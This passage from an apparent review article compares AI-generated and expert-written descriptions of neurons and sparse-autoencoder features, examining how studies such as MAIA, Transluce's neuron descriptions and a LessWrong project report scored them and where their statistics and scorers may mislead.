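| ResNet-152, first convolution | 10 | 7.28 | 3.53 | 7.83 | 3.16 |
| ResNet-152, block 1 | 15 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-152, block 2 | 20 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-152, block 3 | 25 | 1.28 | 0.70 | 2.59 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-152, block 4 | 30 | 7.10 | 1.74 | 7.89 | 1.99 |
| DINO, layer 1 | 5 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| DINO, layer 3 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
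| DINO, layer 5 | 20 | 1.33 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| DINO, layer 7 | 20 | 1.67 | 0.82 | 2.58 | 0.54 |
| DINO, layer 9 | 25 | 6.31 | −0.81 | 8.64 | −1.06 |
| DINO, layer 11 | 25 | −1.41 | −1.84 | −0.61 | −2.49 |
| CLIP, block 1 | 10 | 2.10 | 2.07 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| CLIP, block 2 | 20 | 2.78 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.81 |
| CLIP, block 3 | 30 | 2.27 | 1.70 | 2.41 | 1.96 |
| CLIP, block 4 | 40 | 4.90 | 1.39 | 4.92 | 1.29 |

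The researchers' descriptions led to higher positive activation in the later layers of all three models, although their lead in CLIP's last block is negligible. MAIA's descriptions led to higher positive activation in most of the early layers, but this is little evidence that they were better. In CLIP's first block, MAIA's positive pictures activated the neurons hardly more than its neutral ones did (2.10 against 2.07). The researchers' positive pictures activated them less than the neutral ones did, so neither description was much use for these neurons. Early neurons often respond to edges and textures, which are hard to describe and even harder to draw on request.

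The researchers' lead matters more in the later layers, where descriptions work, but it rests on small samples there. In ResNet's third block, the researchers labelled about six neurons, and their lead of 1.31 per neuron totals only about 8 units of activation. One neuron that responds very strongly could account for the whole lead.

Strongly responding neurons also dominate the overall averages, because the team averaged raw activations. Layer 9 accounts for about four fifths of the DINO average for both MAIA and the researchers. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem in their SASC score by dividing each component's responses by their standard deviation.

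Like other tests that create new inputs, this one also says little about whether a description is too narrow.

### Crowd workers' predictions for the same neurons

An appendix to *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* contains a better comparison, because it uses the same 25 neurons per model for all three writers and real photographs instead of generated pictures. For each task, ten crowd workers read one description of a neuron and tried to pick, from four sets of four photographs, the set that strongly activated it. The other three sets were random, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

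| Model | With MILAN's descriptions | With MAIA's | With the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The researchers' descriptions led to the best predictions for every model, averaging about 79%, against 70% for MAIA and 57% for the older method, MILAN. MAIA therefore closed roughly three fifths of the gap between MILAN and the researchers. The researchers' lead was largest on DINO, at 14 points. That result fits the recalculated average of 2.75 much better than the published 1.97.

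The researchers' average lead of 8.4 points is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Each percentage is based on about 250 votes. If all the votes were independent, the lead would have a margin of error of about 4 points. If votes on the same neuron have a correlation of 0.3, the margin grows to about 8 points, just under the lead itself. This second margin is somewhat too wide, because all three writers described the same neurons, so differences in the neurons' difficulty partly cancel out.

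Because the wrong answers were random photographs, descriptions that were too broad would have lost few points, whoever wrote them.

### The contest on synthetic neurons

The team also built more than 80 synthetic neurons to compare descriptions with a known answer. An object detector looks for a named concept in a picture, a second model marks the region it occupies, and the detector's score serves as the neuron's activation. About half of these neurons respond to a single concept, such as "tail" or "pizza". Some respond to either of two concepts, such as dogs or cars. The rest respond to one concept only when another is also in the picture, such as a dog when there is a leash.

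The concepts came from MILANNOTATIONS, the collection of crowd-written sentences that MILAN learned from, so MILAN should have had a suitable vocabulary. The team checked by hand that the detector could reliably find every concept. The comparison therefore covered only things that such a detector can find, and left out the edges and simple shapes that some real neurons respond to. The method cannot imitate, for example, real neurons that respond to a pattern of spokes, whether in flower petals or a bicycle wheel.

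MAIA and MILAN described the synthetic neurons, and the researchers again described a quarter of them. For each comparison, ten crowd workers saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the one that matched the label better. In one example, the label was "tail" and the descriptions were "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The workers preferred MAIA to MILAN in 73% of votes, the researchers to MILAN in 83%, and MAIA to the researchers in 53%.

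These judges compared only the texts, without seeing any pictures or activations. That is a reasonable way to find out who identified the concept but a poor way to detect finer differences. If a neuron responds to pizza and both writers say so, a judge can choose only by wording, and the votes will tend towards 50%. With so many simple concepts in the set, a result close to 50% would be unsurprising even if one writer were better on the difficult neurons.

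### Does 53% show parity?

The 53% also comes with far more uncertainty than the paper suggests. A quarter of the synthetic neurons is about 21, and ten votes on each make about 210 votes. Even if those votes are all independent, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.53 \times 0.47}{210}} \approx 0.07$$

so MAIA's true win rate could be anywhere from 46% to 60%. With a correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same neuron, the 210 votes are worth only about 57, and the range becomes 40% to 66%. MAIA may have been clearly worse than the researchers, clearly better, or the same.

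The paper reports a 95% confidence interval of ±0.001 for this result, which is impossibly small for 210 votes. A margin that narrow would take nearly a million votes. The team may have reported the square of the standard error by mistake, since the standard error for 210 votes is about 0.034 and its square is 0.0012. The intervals reported for the two other comparisons are also within a factor of two of their squared standard errors.

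The results against MILAN give a second estimate. MAIA's odds of beating MILAN were 0.73 to 0.27, or 2.7 to 1, and the researchers' odds were 0.83 to 0.17, or 4.9 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, MAIA should then beat the researchers with probability

$$\frac{2.7}{2.7 + 4.9} \approx 0.36$$

which is a clear defeat where the direct comparison gave a narrow win. If all votes were independent, a gap between 36% and 53% would be hard to put down to chance. With correlated votes, chance is a possible explanation.

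Another explanation is that the comparisons used different neurons. The 73% against MILAN appears to cover the full synthetic set, while both results involving the researchers cover only their quarter. All three results agree only if MAIA beat MILAN in about 85% of votes on that quarter and about 69% on the other neurons. A difference that large would take some luck in the choice of 21 neurons, but it is not far-fetched. The team could settle this by counting only the votes between MAIA and MILAN on the researchers' quarter.

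The judges may also have used different standards in different comparisons. The paper's data cannot separate these explanations. The direct estimate is more relevant, but the indirect one agrees better with the workers' predictions on real neurons, where the researchers were ahead on every model.

### How MAIA went wrong

The most important failure here is confirmation bias. MAIA sometimes generated a picture that activated the neuron more strongly than any exemplar, treated that picture as showing what the neuron responds to, and stopped. In one case the picture was an underwater scene, and MAIA's description was too specific because it had tried nothing else. The image test described above would hardly penalize this mistake, because GPT-4 would write more prompts for underwater scenes and the neuron would probably respond to them.

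MAIA's instructions may have contributed. Its prompts for two related tasks include an instruction to update its hypotheses only when an image produces a higher activation than earlier experiments did. Under that rule, the agent would ignore images that should activate the neuron but don't, which are often the best evidence against a hypothesis.

The image tools also caused errors. Stable Diffusion often gave an attribute to the wrong object. InstructPix2Pix was unreliable at unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and at removing things, so the team told MAIA to ask for replacements instead. If MAIA asks for a dog without a bow tie and the picture still shows the bow tie, anyone who trusts the request over the picture will misinterpret the activation. The researchers used the same tools, but they may have been quicker to notice and discard a faulty picture.

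### How much did experimenting help?

The team reran MAIA with some tools removed or replaced, using only the neurons the researchers had labelled. When MAIA could look up exemplars but could not generate pictures, its average positive activation was 3.53 on ResNet-152, 1.48 on DINO and 2.34 on CLIP. With pictures from Stable Diffusion, the figures were 3.56, 1.98 and 3.62. Creating test images made almost no difference on ResNet-152 but a large difference on CLIP.

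When the agent used DALL-E 3, a better image generator, its averages rose to 4.64 on ResNet-152 and 4.34 on CLIP but fell to 1.88 on DINO. The team concluded that the agent's tools may have been limiting its performance. Its new averages on ResNet-152 and CLIP exceed the researchers' 4.15 and 3.29, but the researchers had used Stable Diffusion, and a better generator might have helped them just as much.

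These reruns cover the quarter of the neurons that the researchers studied, so they also offer a rough check on the mismatch between the columns. MAIA's results with Stable Diffusion are close to its averages for all 100 neurons, which suggests that the researchers' quarter was not especially easy. The check is rough because the table labels its columns by image source, so it is unclear whether the versions with generators could also look up exemplars.

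A more practical experiment measured MAIA's usefulness without judging its descriptions. The team trained a small classifier to recognize four breeds of dog in pictures where each breed usually appeared against a particular background. The test pictures had different pairings, so a classifier that relied on the background would fail. MAIA started with 50 informative neurons in the last layer, tested which ones responded to a single breed whatever the background, and kept 22. A simple classifier based on those 22 neurons was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original model and 75.7% for a classifier based on 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. The statistical method did better than MAIA, at 86.5%, when it had a small set of pictures with balanced backgrounds, which MAIA was not given. This is good evidence that the agent's experiments can be useful, but it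 doesn't show how MAIA compares with experts, because no researcher chose neurons for the same classifier.

### Reruns with newer models

GPT-4V is now far behind the best available models, so MAIA's 2024 results are a poor guide to what a current agent could do. Later work has replaced the underlying model and applied the agent to new components, but it did not have another group of researchers describe the same neurons.

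*Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used crowd workers to evaluate automatic descriptions, reran MAIA on neurons from late layers of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. It used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was cheaper than GPT-4V and performed better. The first attempt produced no description for about 10 ResNet-50 neurons and 20 ViT-B/16 neurons, so the runs had to be repeated. Open vision-language models did not work as substitutes because they wrote code that would not run, accepted only one image at a time, and with long prompts lost track of the images and attended only to the last few words. An open-model version of the agent, OpenMAIA, appeared at a workshop in late 2025.

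*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* presents a system that helps address MAIA's main weakness. The system proposes several competing hypotheses about a feature and tests them against each other with prompts written for that purpose. An agent that has to consider a rival explanation is less likely to stop at the first striking example. On features of Google's Gemma-2 models, the system's descriptions were better than one-shot descriptions.

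The old failure still occurs, however. In October 2026 *AnyBottle* used MAIA to name the visual concepts an image classifier relied on. MAIA named one "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the pictures that activated the concept more plausibly showed the handle of a chainsaw. The pictures had a gripped mechanical handle in common, and the name was more specific than that evidence supported. A reader could catch the error because the classifier used only a few dozen concepts, so someone could look through the pictures for each. *AnyBottle* recommends that a person check all such names before anyone relies on them.

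## Do automated descriptions score higher than those people write?

The MAIA team tested descriptions with generated pictures and paid crowd workers, which takes time and money. Most other comparisons give people and an AI system a fixed set of evidence and compute a score automatically. In May 2023, OpenAI reported that people scored higher than GPT-4. In four other studies, published between May 2023 and September 2026, the AI system scored about the same as people or higher. Better models may not explain the change, because the studies also used different people, components and scoring methods, and any of these can affect who scores higher.

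### GPT-4 against paid contractors

Bills and colleagues had contractors describe GPT-2 neurons as a baseline for GPT-4's descriptions. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "even GPT-4 gives worse explanations than humans". The announcement doesn't include the contractors' score or the number of neurons they described, so it doesn't show how large the gap was.

GPT-4's descriptions scored low. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 scored 0.8 or more, about one in 300, and OpenAI says most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised each description based on how the neuron responded to them.

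Part of the difficulty was that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, the team also searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe. Starting from a random combination, they repeatedly generated a description and adjusted the combination to fit it better. In layer 10, the resulting combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. The gain is somewhat inflated because the search optimizes the score directly. Still, the gain is more than twice the largest gap between people and AI in any later study that used the same kind of score.

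*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) raises doubts about what those low scores measured. It reanalyzed the passages used to score 400 of the neurons. The files list each neuron's most activating passages first. A rule that ignores the descriptions and predicts activity in the first five passages and none in the rest scores 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the descriptions.

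The rule works because the simulation score rewards two different abilities. Chen splits the correlation into

$$r = \sqrt{(1-b)(1-\hat b)}\; r_{\text{token}} + \sqrt{b\,\hat b}\; r_{\text{passage}}$$

where $r_{\text{token}}$ measures how well the predictions pick out the right tokens within passages, and $r_{\text{passage}}$ how well they tell active passages from inactive ones. $b$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat b$ is the same share for the predictions. The rule earns its whole score from the second term.

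This shortcut doesn't depend on who wrote the description, so it can't explain why the contractors beat GPT-4. But it lets a writer score quite well by naming the general subject of the strongest passages, without working out which words matter. None of the studies below reports how much of the gap between people and AI comes from each term.

### GPT-3 against published descriptions

The same month, Singh and colleagues got the opposite result with SASC, a system that used an older model, GPT-3, to write descriptions. The human descriptions came from researchers who had described components of the language model BERT for their own 2021 paper. Those components, called transformer factors, are forerunners of SAE features.

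SASC's descriptions scored higher than the researchers' in 61% of 31 cases. That win rate is too uncertain to be strong evidence, but SASC's average score was also higher. Sentences written from its descriptions raised a component's response by an average of 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for sentences written from the researchers' descriptions.

Some of the pairs hardly seem to describe the same component. For the one the researchers called a "repetitive structure detector", SASC produced "versions or translations", and for "Unit exchange with parentheses" it produced "names of places, people, or things". SASC works from three-word fragments, so it can't detect a structure that runs through a whole sentence, which Singh and colleagues list among its limitations. The scoring may also put the researchers' descriptions at a disadvantage. GPT-3 writes ten sentences from each description,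 and "repetitive structure detector" gives very little indication of what to write. A correct description of a structure could easily score lower than a vague description of a topic.

If the comparison reused the scores from the selection, picking the best of five candidates by the deciding score could account for most of SASC's lead of 0.6. For a rough estimate, suppose a component's responses to individual sentences have a standard deviation of 1. A score based on ten fitting and ten unrelated sentences then has a random error of about $\sqrt{1/10 + 1/10} \approx 0.45$. If all five candidates were equally good, the highest of their scores would be about $1.16 \times 0.45 \approx 0.52$ too high on average.

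This is close to the worst case, because real drafts differ in quality and the selection often picks a better one. Singh and colleagues also tested SASC on 54 artificial components with known answers. It identified 88% of them, compared with 75% without the selection step. Choosing among drafts therefore improves the descriptions, but it also favors drafts that scored well by chance, so a fair comparison would score the winning draft again on fresh sentences.

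### One researcher and 35 features

EleutherAI compared human and model-written descriptions in July 2024, using features from a GPT-2 SAE with about 130,000 features. One author described 35 features, and language models described 350. Llama-3 70B scored all the descriptions by detection and fuzzing, and EleutherAI's post concludes that the models' descriptions are similar to the human ones.

A "similar" result on 35 features could still mean that either the researcher or the models were a few points better. If balanced accuracy varies from feature to feature with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average over 35 features has a margin of error of about 5 points.

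The fuzzing scores may also have been too insensitive to show differences between good writers. EleutherAI found that the scorer largely failed to reject passages with the wrong tokens marked. A scorer that accepts nearly every marked passage gets close to 50% balanced accuracy regardless of the description, which makes all writers' scores more similar.

The researcher may also have had other aims. EleutherAI warns that people do not always write descriptions to score well on detection and fuzzing, and that descriptions people find good might need a different test. Someone labelling a feature would normally look at more than exemplars, such as which next words the feature makes more likely. When EleutherAI gave models this kind of extra information, their scores did not improve significantly, and their descriptions tended to become vague. However, detection and fuzzing give little credit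 for describing a feature's effect on the output.

### Twenty-five drafts against three

The most informative of these comparisons is in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, October 2024), from the interpretability group Transluce. The group generated descriptions for all 458,752 neurons in the main processing layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's.

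The method depends on writing many drafts. For each neuron, a version of GPT-4o-mini writes 25 descriptions, each based on a different selection of 10 to 20 exemplars with the most activating tokens highlighted. A scorer uses each draft to predict activations on 25 other passages, 20 that activate the neuron strongly and 5 random ones. The method keeps the draft with the highest simulation score. Neurons in this model can also have strongly negative activations, so each neuron gets a second description for those. For example, one neuron is strongly negative on texts about the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast".

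Extra drafts help because the method needs only one good description. In one published example, a neuron's exemplars include "ABLE", "NOTABUG" and the Italian word "stabilito". Most of the drafts for this neuron were useless. One, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01. But another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

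The average score of the best draft rises quickly over the first few drafts and then more slowly. It follows a power law closely enough that Choi and colleagues could predict the scores for 26 to 50 drafts from those for 25 or fewer. They also trained GPT-4o-mini on the winning drafts for 2,000 neurons, which made good drafts more common. Without this training, the model would need about 150 drafts to match 50 from the trained version.

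To choose a person to compare with the AI system, the team had four experts describe a few neurons each. The expert whose descriptions scored consistently highest, who was also an author of the study, then described the 100 neurons. This annotator worked from the same pool of exemplars as the AI system and could revise each draft after seeing its score. The work took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron, with an average of three drafts each.

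For both writers, the team chose the best draft using one set of passages and compared the chosen drafts on another. This avoids the problem with SASC's scores, because a draft that scored well on the first set by luck has no advantage on the second. The AI system won on 75 of the 100 neurons, with a 95% interval of roughly 67 to 83. Based on the reported significance level, the true gap in average score is probably between 0.04 and 0.08.

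Much of this design favours the human side. The annotator was the best of four on the same score used in the comparison, and could check that score while writing. As an author, the annotator had some interest in seeing the automated method win, but was probably not a weak comparison. The more serious limitation is that there was only one annotator, so testing a hundred neurons gives a good estimate of how this person compares with the method but a poor estimate of how experts in general do.

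The number of drafts favours the AI system. If the quality of drafts follows a normal distribution, the best of 25 will on average be 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 3 will be 0.85 above it. The difference is 1.12 standard deviations. The extra drafts would therefore account for the entire gap of 0.06 if the real quality of drafts for the same neuron had a standard deviation of just

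$$\frac{0.06}{1.12} \approx 0.054$$

The variation is plausibly at least this large, since drafts for one neuron scored from 0.01 to 0.86. The calculation is rough because the annotator's drafts were successive revisions, not independent attempts. Even so, the annotator might well have beaten a single AI draft, but Choi and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The comparison is fair for someone who needs descriptions of half a million neurons, since they can get 25 automated drafts of each for about five cents per neuron, and no expert will write that many at that price. But the result doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini is better than an expert at working out what a set of exemplars has in common.

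The scorer is another possible source of bias. The team had trained it, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, to predict activations from AI-written descriptions, so it might have been better at using descriptions in that style. They scored both sets again with Llama-3.1-70B, which had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 for the AI system and 0.34 for the annotator, and the AI system won on 65 neurons. This gap is less certain and could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.07. However, the lead as a percentage of the annotator's score was about the same with both scorers, at 11% and 12%. The scorer's training does not seem to explain the result, though a scorer from outside the Llama family would have been a stronger check.

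A trained scorer can also learn to predict activations with little help from the description. Chen trained a small scorer on GPT-2 features, then trained another of the same design without descriptions, which reached 83% of the first one's score. The passages in that test were unusually easy to exploit because the strongest activation was nearly always in the middle. If the Transluce scorer had learned similar patterns, both writers' scores would be too high, and the difference between them would probably look smaller than it should.

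The gap in scores can be hard to see in the descriptions themselves. For one neuron, the AI system wrote "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by three examples, and scored 0.83. The annotator wrote "Terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by seven examples, and scored 0.74. Few readers would prefer one to the other, yet the 0.09 difference is larger than the average gap in the study.

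Because 20 of the 25 scoring passages activate the neuron strongly, neither writer had much reason to avoid overly broad descriptions. As a result, in Transluce's own tool for inspecting the model, neurons labelled as being about the Bible activated on unrelated text. The team concluded that tools like this need more precise descriptions and a score that measures precision.

### Branches and water

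*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) compares descriptions from online survey participants with descriptions from Gemma, Google's family of open models. Both described two SAE features in a vision model processing photographs of birds. One feature responds to branches and the other to water.

Gemma worked from captions instead of the photographs themselves. The team cut each photograph into a grid of 16 squares and had another model, LLaVA, caption each square. Gemma read the captions for five photographs, along with the feature's activation on each square, and wrote a description. It then used this description to predict the activations on ten more photographs, five that activated the feature strongly and five random ones. The participants did the same using the photographs. To make the task easier for them, the team reduced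 the activation scale from 0–10 to 0–2.

| Feature | Gemma's score | Participants' average | Standard deviation among participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

These averages cover 16 of the 21 participants. The team removed the other five because their descriptions were missing or very unspecific. Removing them should have raised the human average, if it had any effect.

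Gemma scored clearly higher than the average participant, but the test doesn't show that its descriptions were better. Most participants correctly wrote that the features responded to branches and water, much as Gemma did. They then had to rate 160 squares per feature by eye, which the participants found much harder, according to Chiaburu and colleagues. They probably lost most of their points there. If Gemma had also made predictions from the participants' descriptions, the test would have separated skill at describing features from skill at rating squares.

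The participants also varied widely. Given the large standard deviations, two or three of the 16 probably beat Gemma on each feature. Six of the 20 test photographs contained no activation, and Gemma recognized four of them. Seven participants recognized all or nearly all of the six, and they had written more detailed descriptions than the rest.

Two features are far too few to represent an SAE, and these two were easy. The team picked them from the most strongly activating features, and nearly everyone can recognize a branch. Gemma's average over 200 features of the same SAE was only 0.35, although this was measured on the finer activation scale. Nothing in the paper suggests that the participants had any experience with interpretability, so it offers no evidence about experts.

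### Better models or different tests?

Listing the five comparisons side by side shows how little they have in common.

| Study | People | Components | Scoring | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Contractors | GPT-2 neurons | Simulation by GPT-4 | People |
| Singh and colleagues, May 2023 | Authors of an earlier paper | 31 BERT factors | Sentences written by GPT-3 | AI |
| EleutherAI, July 2024 | One author | 35 GPT-2 SAE features | Detection and fuzzing by Llama-3 70B | About equal |
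| Choi and colleagues, October 2024 | One author, best of four experts | 100 Llama neurons | Simulation by two Llama models | AI |
| Chiaburu and colleagues, September 2026 | 16 survey participants | 2 vision SAE features | Each side's own predictions | AI |

OpenAI and EleutherAI both found that better models write higher-scoring descriptions when the components and scoring are held fixed and only the model changes. But model quality can't explain why, in May 2023, GPT-4 scored lower than contractors while the weaker GPT-3 scored higher than published researchers. The choice of test and of people to compare against must have mattered more in those two results than the choice of model.

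Scores also cannot be compared across studies. Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151 for the OpenAI work and 0.55 for their own annotator, but they studied a different model with different text. Rating the same descriptions with a different scorer lowered that annotator's average from 0.55 to 0.34, a drop more than three times the gap between the annotator and the AI system. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) likewise attributes most of the variance in automated scores to choices in the pipeline.

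None of the later studies had a newer model describe the same neurons as the 2023 contractors and scored both sets of descriptions the same way, so we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from better models. The Transluce result is the best evidence that AI descriptions can outscore an expert's, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, so a current model would probably do better on the same test. But the expert in that test could only read exemplars and revise. In the MAIA study, published the same year, researchers could run experiments on the neurons, and their descriptions of real neurons led to better predictions than the agent's.

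## Do higher scores mean better descriptions?

In most of the comparisons that AI systems have won, the people worked from exemplars and could not run experiments. In a project report that Parkhamchuk and Payne posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, interpretability researchers described features with a full set of experimental tools. Their descriptions still scored much lower than those of two AI methods, but they were better by the criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne had set for a good description. The result therefore raises doubts about the scores as well as about the researchers.

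The study used Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B and an SAE with about 16,000 features in layer 20. The first AI method was Delphi, an open-source library from EleutherAI that writes one-shot descriptions from exemplars. The second was an agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built to correct Delphi's mistakes. The researchers worked on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up a feature's exemplars, trying new prompts, and steering the model by changing the feature's activation as it writes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the descriptions for both AI methods and did the scoring.

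### Delphi's failures

Before building the agent, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's descriptions of the SAE's first 50 features by hand. They wanted each description to cover most of the feature's activations, be at most two short sentences long, stay accurate on edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 descriptions (38%) failed this check.

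| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Long lists of tokens that miss a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Missed that the feature is mainly about the output | 7 | Input patterns, for a feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing days and times, for temporal information in formal event announcements |
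| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that activates on tokens ending in "u" |

The failure rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 50 features, and its 95% interval is about 25% to 51%. The two authors also chose the criteria and judged the descriptions themselves, and a more lenient reviewer might have passed some of the 19 that failed. For example, the three unclear descriptions were technically correct. The seven that missed an effect on the output were almost bound to fail, because Delphi doesn't use information about which words a feature makes more likely.

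The agent had tools to address each kind of failure. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, steer the model, and write sentences meant to disprove its own hypothesis. For a feature that seemed to respond to "video", it wrote sentences about music videos, found that the feature stayed inactive, and concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence. It also corrected some of Delphi's errors. Delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent found that the feature responds to nouns related to television.

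### Three writers and one scorer

Parkhamchuk and Payne scored all three writers on 27 features.

| Writer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The report's summary gives 58% for the researchers, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The 58% is a detection score, but the other two figures are averages of all three scores. On the three-score average, the researchers were 14 points behind the agent and 16 behind Delphi. On detection alone, they were 23 and 27 points behind.

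If the three writers had been equally likely to win each feature, the researchers would have won one or none of the 27 only about once in 4,000 tries, so chance is not a plausible explanation for how few they won. The agent and Delphi look about equal.

Guessing gives about 50% on detection and fuzzing, and the researchers scored only 8 or 9 points higher. Taken at face value, these scores mean that descriptions by people who had studied the features with good tools gave Haiku almost no information about when the features activate.

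The embedding scores make this hard to believe. For this test, Delphi uses a separate model to turn the description and each passage into a list of numbers, then checks whether the activating passages are closer to the description than the other passages are. No model has to apply the description as a yes-or-no rule. The researchers were less than 2 points behind on this test. This similarity mostly reflects subject matter, so the test could easily miss errors of detail, but the researchers had evidently identified roughly the right subjects.

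### How extra detail cost 38 points

Delphi described feature 1 as "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The human description scored 59%. It covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature.

Nearly all of the 38.5-point drop must come from Haiku misapplying the human description. Every passage that fits Delphi's description also fits the human one, so a scorer that applied both correctly would accept at least as many activating passages with the human version. The human version could score lower only by also admitting inactive passages that contain "thus far" or "to date". If activating and inactive passages count equally, a drop this large would require 77% of the inactive passages to contain one of those phrases, far more than ordinary text would.

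Delphi's high score is easier to defend. A score of 97.5% means Haiku rejected at most 5% of the activating passages, so "thus far" and "to date" are probably rare, and "so far" is a good enough label for many purposes. But anyone choosing between the two descriptions by score would conclude that the more complete one was nearly useless.

Feature 11 shows a different problem. The researcher found that it anticipates a next word related to applications, and this description scored 55%. Delphi described patterns in the input and scored 85.5%, slightly above its own average, even though Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this feature as an example of the kind Delphi gets wrong. The researcher's description may have scored low even though Haiku applied it correctly, because a description of the next word helps with detection only if Haiku can guess that word from the passage.

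The strangest result is for feature 7, which a researcher described as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. The description scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An empty description should score about 50%, as should one so strict that Haiku rejects every passage. If the two groups of passages count equally, a score of 30.5% means that Haiku accepted inactive passages more often than activating ones. The two authors report that the description was accurate when tested by hand. Either Haiku applied "nonstandard" differently from the researcher, or the description fails on kinds of text that the researcher did not try.

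### Do some features have no good description?

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features themselves may limit how high any method can score. An SAE may split one concept across several features, or a feature may miss some cases of its concept because a more specific feature activates on them instead. A feature may also respond to several unrelated things. No short sentence describes such features well.

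They have some evidence for this. A feature's strongest activations often look tidy, but the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. The agent's scores and Delphi's also have a correlation of 0.81 across features, and the best score falls as features become less tied to a single token. The next table groups the features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that comes from its most common token.

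| Token concentration | Features | Best score | Researchers | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

A ceiling could explain why the agent did no better than Delphi, but not why the researchers did so much worse than both. If the features were limiting the researchers' scores, they should have come closest to the best score on features with one dominant token, where a clean description is easiest to write. Instead, they were 22 points below the best score on those features and 17 points below it on the most diffuse ones.

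The drop in the best score is also ambiguous. Haiku can easily check whether a passage contains a certain token, but checking a grammatical condition is harder. If Haiku is bad at applying the descriptions of diffuse features, the best score would fall for those features even if all their descriptions were good.

The other explanation is that the researchers' descriptions were accurate but Haiku could not use the qualifications in them. The results for feature 1 and the embedding scores both support this. Haiku also wrote the descriptions for Delphi and the agent, and a model may apply descriptions in its own style more accurately, which would favor those two over the researchers. The Transluce team, whose automated descriptions outscored an expert's, checked for a similar bias by scoring both sets again with a second model. The same check would take little compute here.

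Both explanations could be partly right. A careful researcher will list many exceptions when describing a messy feature. If the scorer can't handle exceptions, the most careful writers will lose the most on the messiest features. That would fit the noisy-feature explanation, though the results for features with one dominant token suggest that Haiku also handled descriptions of simple features poorly.

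Artificial features would help separate the two explanations. Suppose researchers built a feature that activates on exactly "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and gave Haiku the correct description. If the score was still around 59%, the scorer's errors would explain it, because a perfect description exists and so there is no ceiling. Schwettmann and colleagues tested the evaluators for their FIND benchmark in this way.

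The next step would be to give the original descriptions and passages for the 27 features to careful people and to a stronger model from another company. If the researchers' descriptions then scored as well as Delphi's or better, Haiku was the main problem. If they still scored far lower, even with readers who had passed the artificial test, they were worse descriptions. If no description of the diffuse features scored much above 77% with any good reader, a ceiling would be the best explanation for those features.

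Even then, a better description might exist that nobody had found. *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, points out that earlier studies usually allowed only one attempt at a description. It proposes that some features seem impossible to describe only because the people or models describing them could not experiment and revise.

### High scores for wrong descriptions

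Researchers began to doubt automatic scores soon after they were introduced. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 audit of GPT-4's neuron descriptions, sampled 300 descriptions from the top 0.6% of OpenAI's collection, those with simulation scores of at least 0.8. The team tested whether each neuron activated on words that fitted its description, using sentences written by GPT-3.5. They also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron, to see whether it fitted the description.

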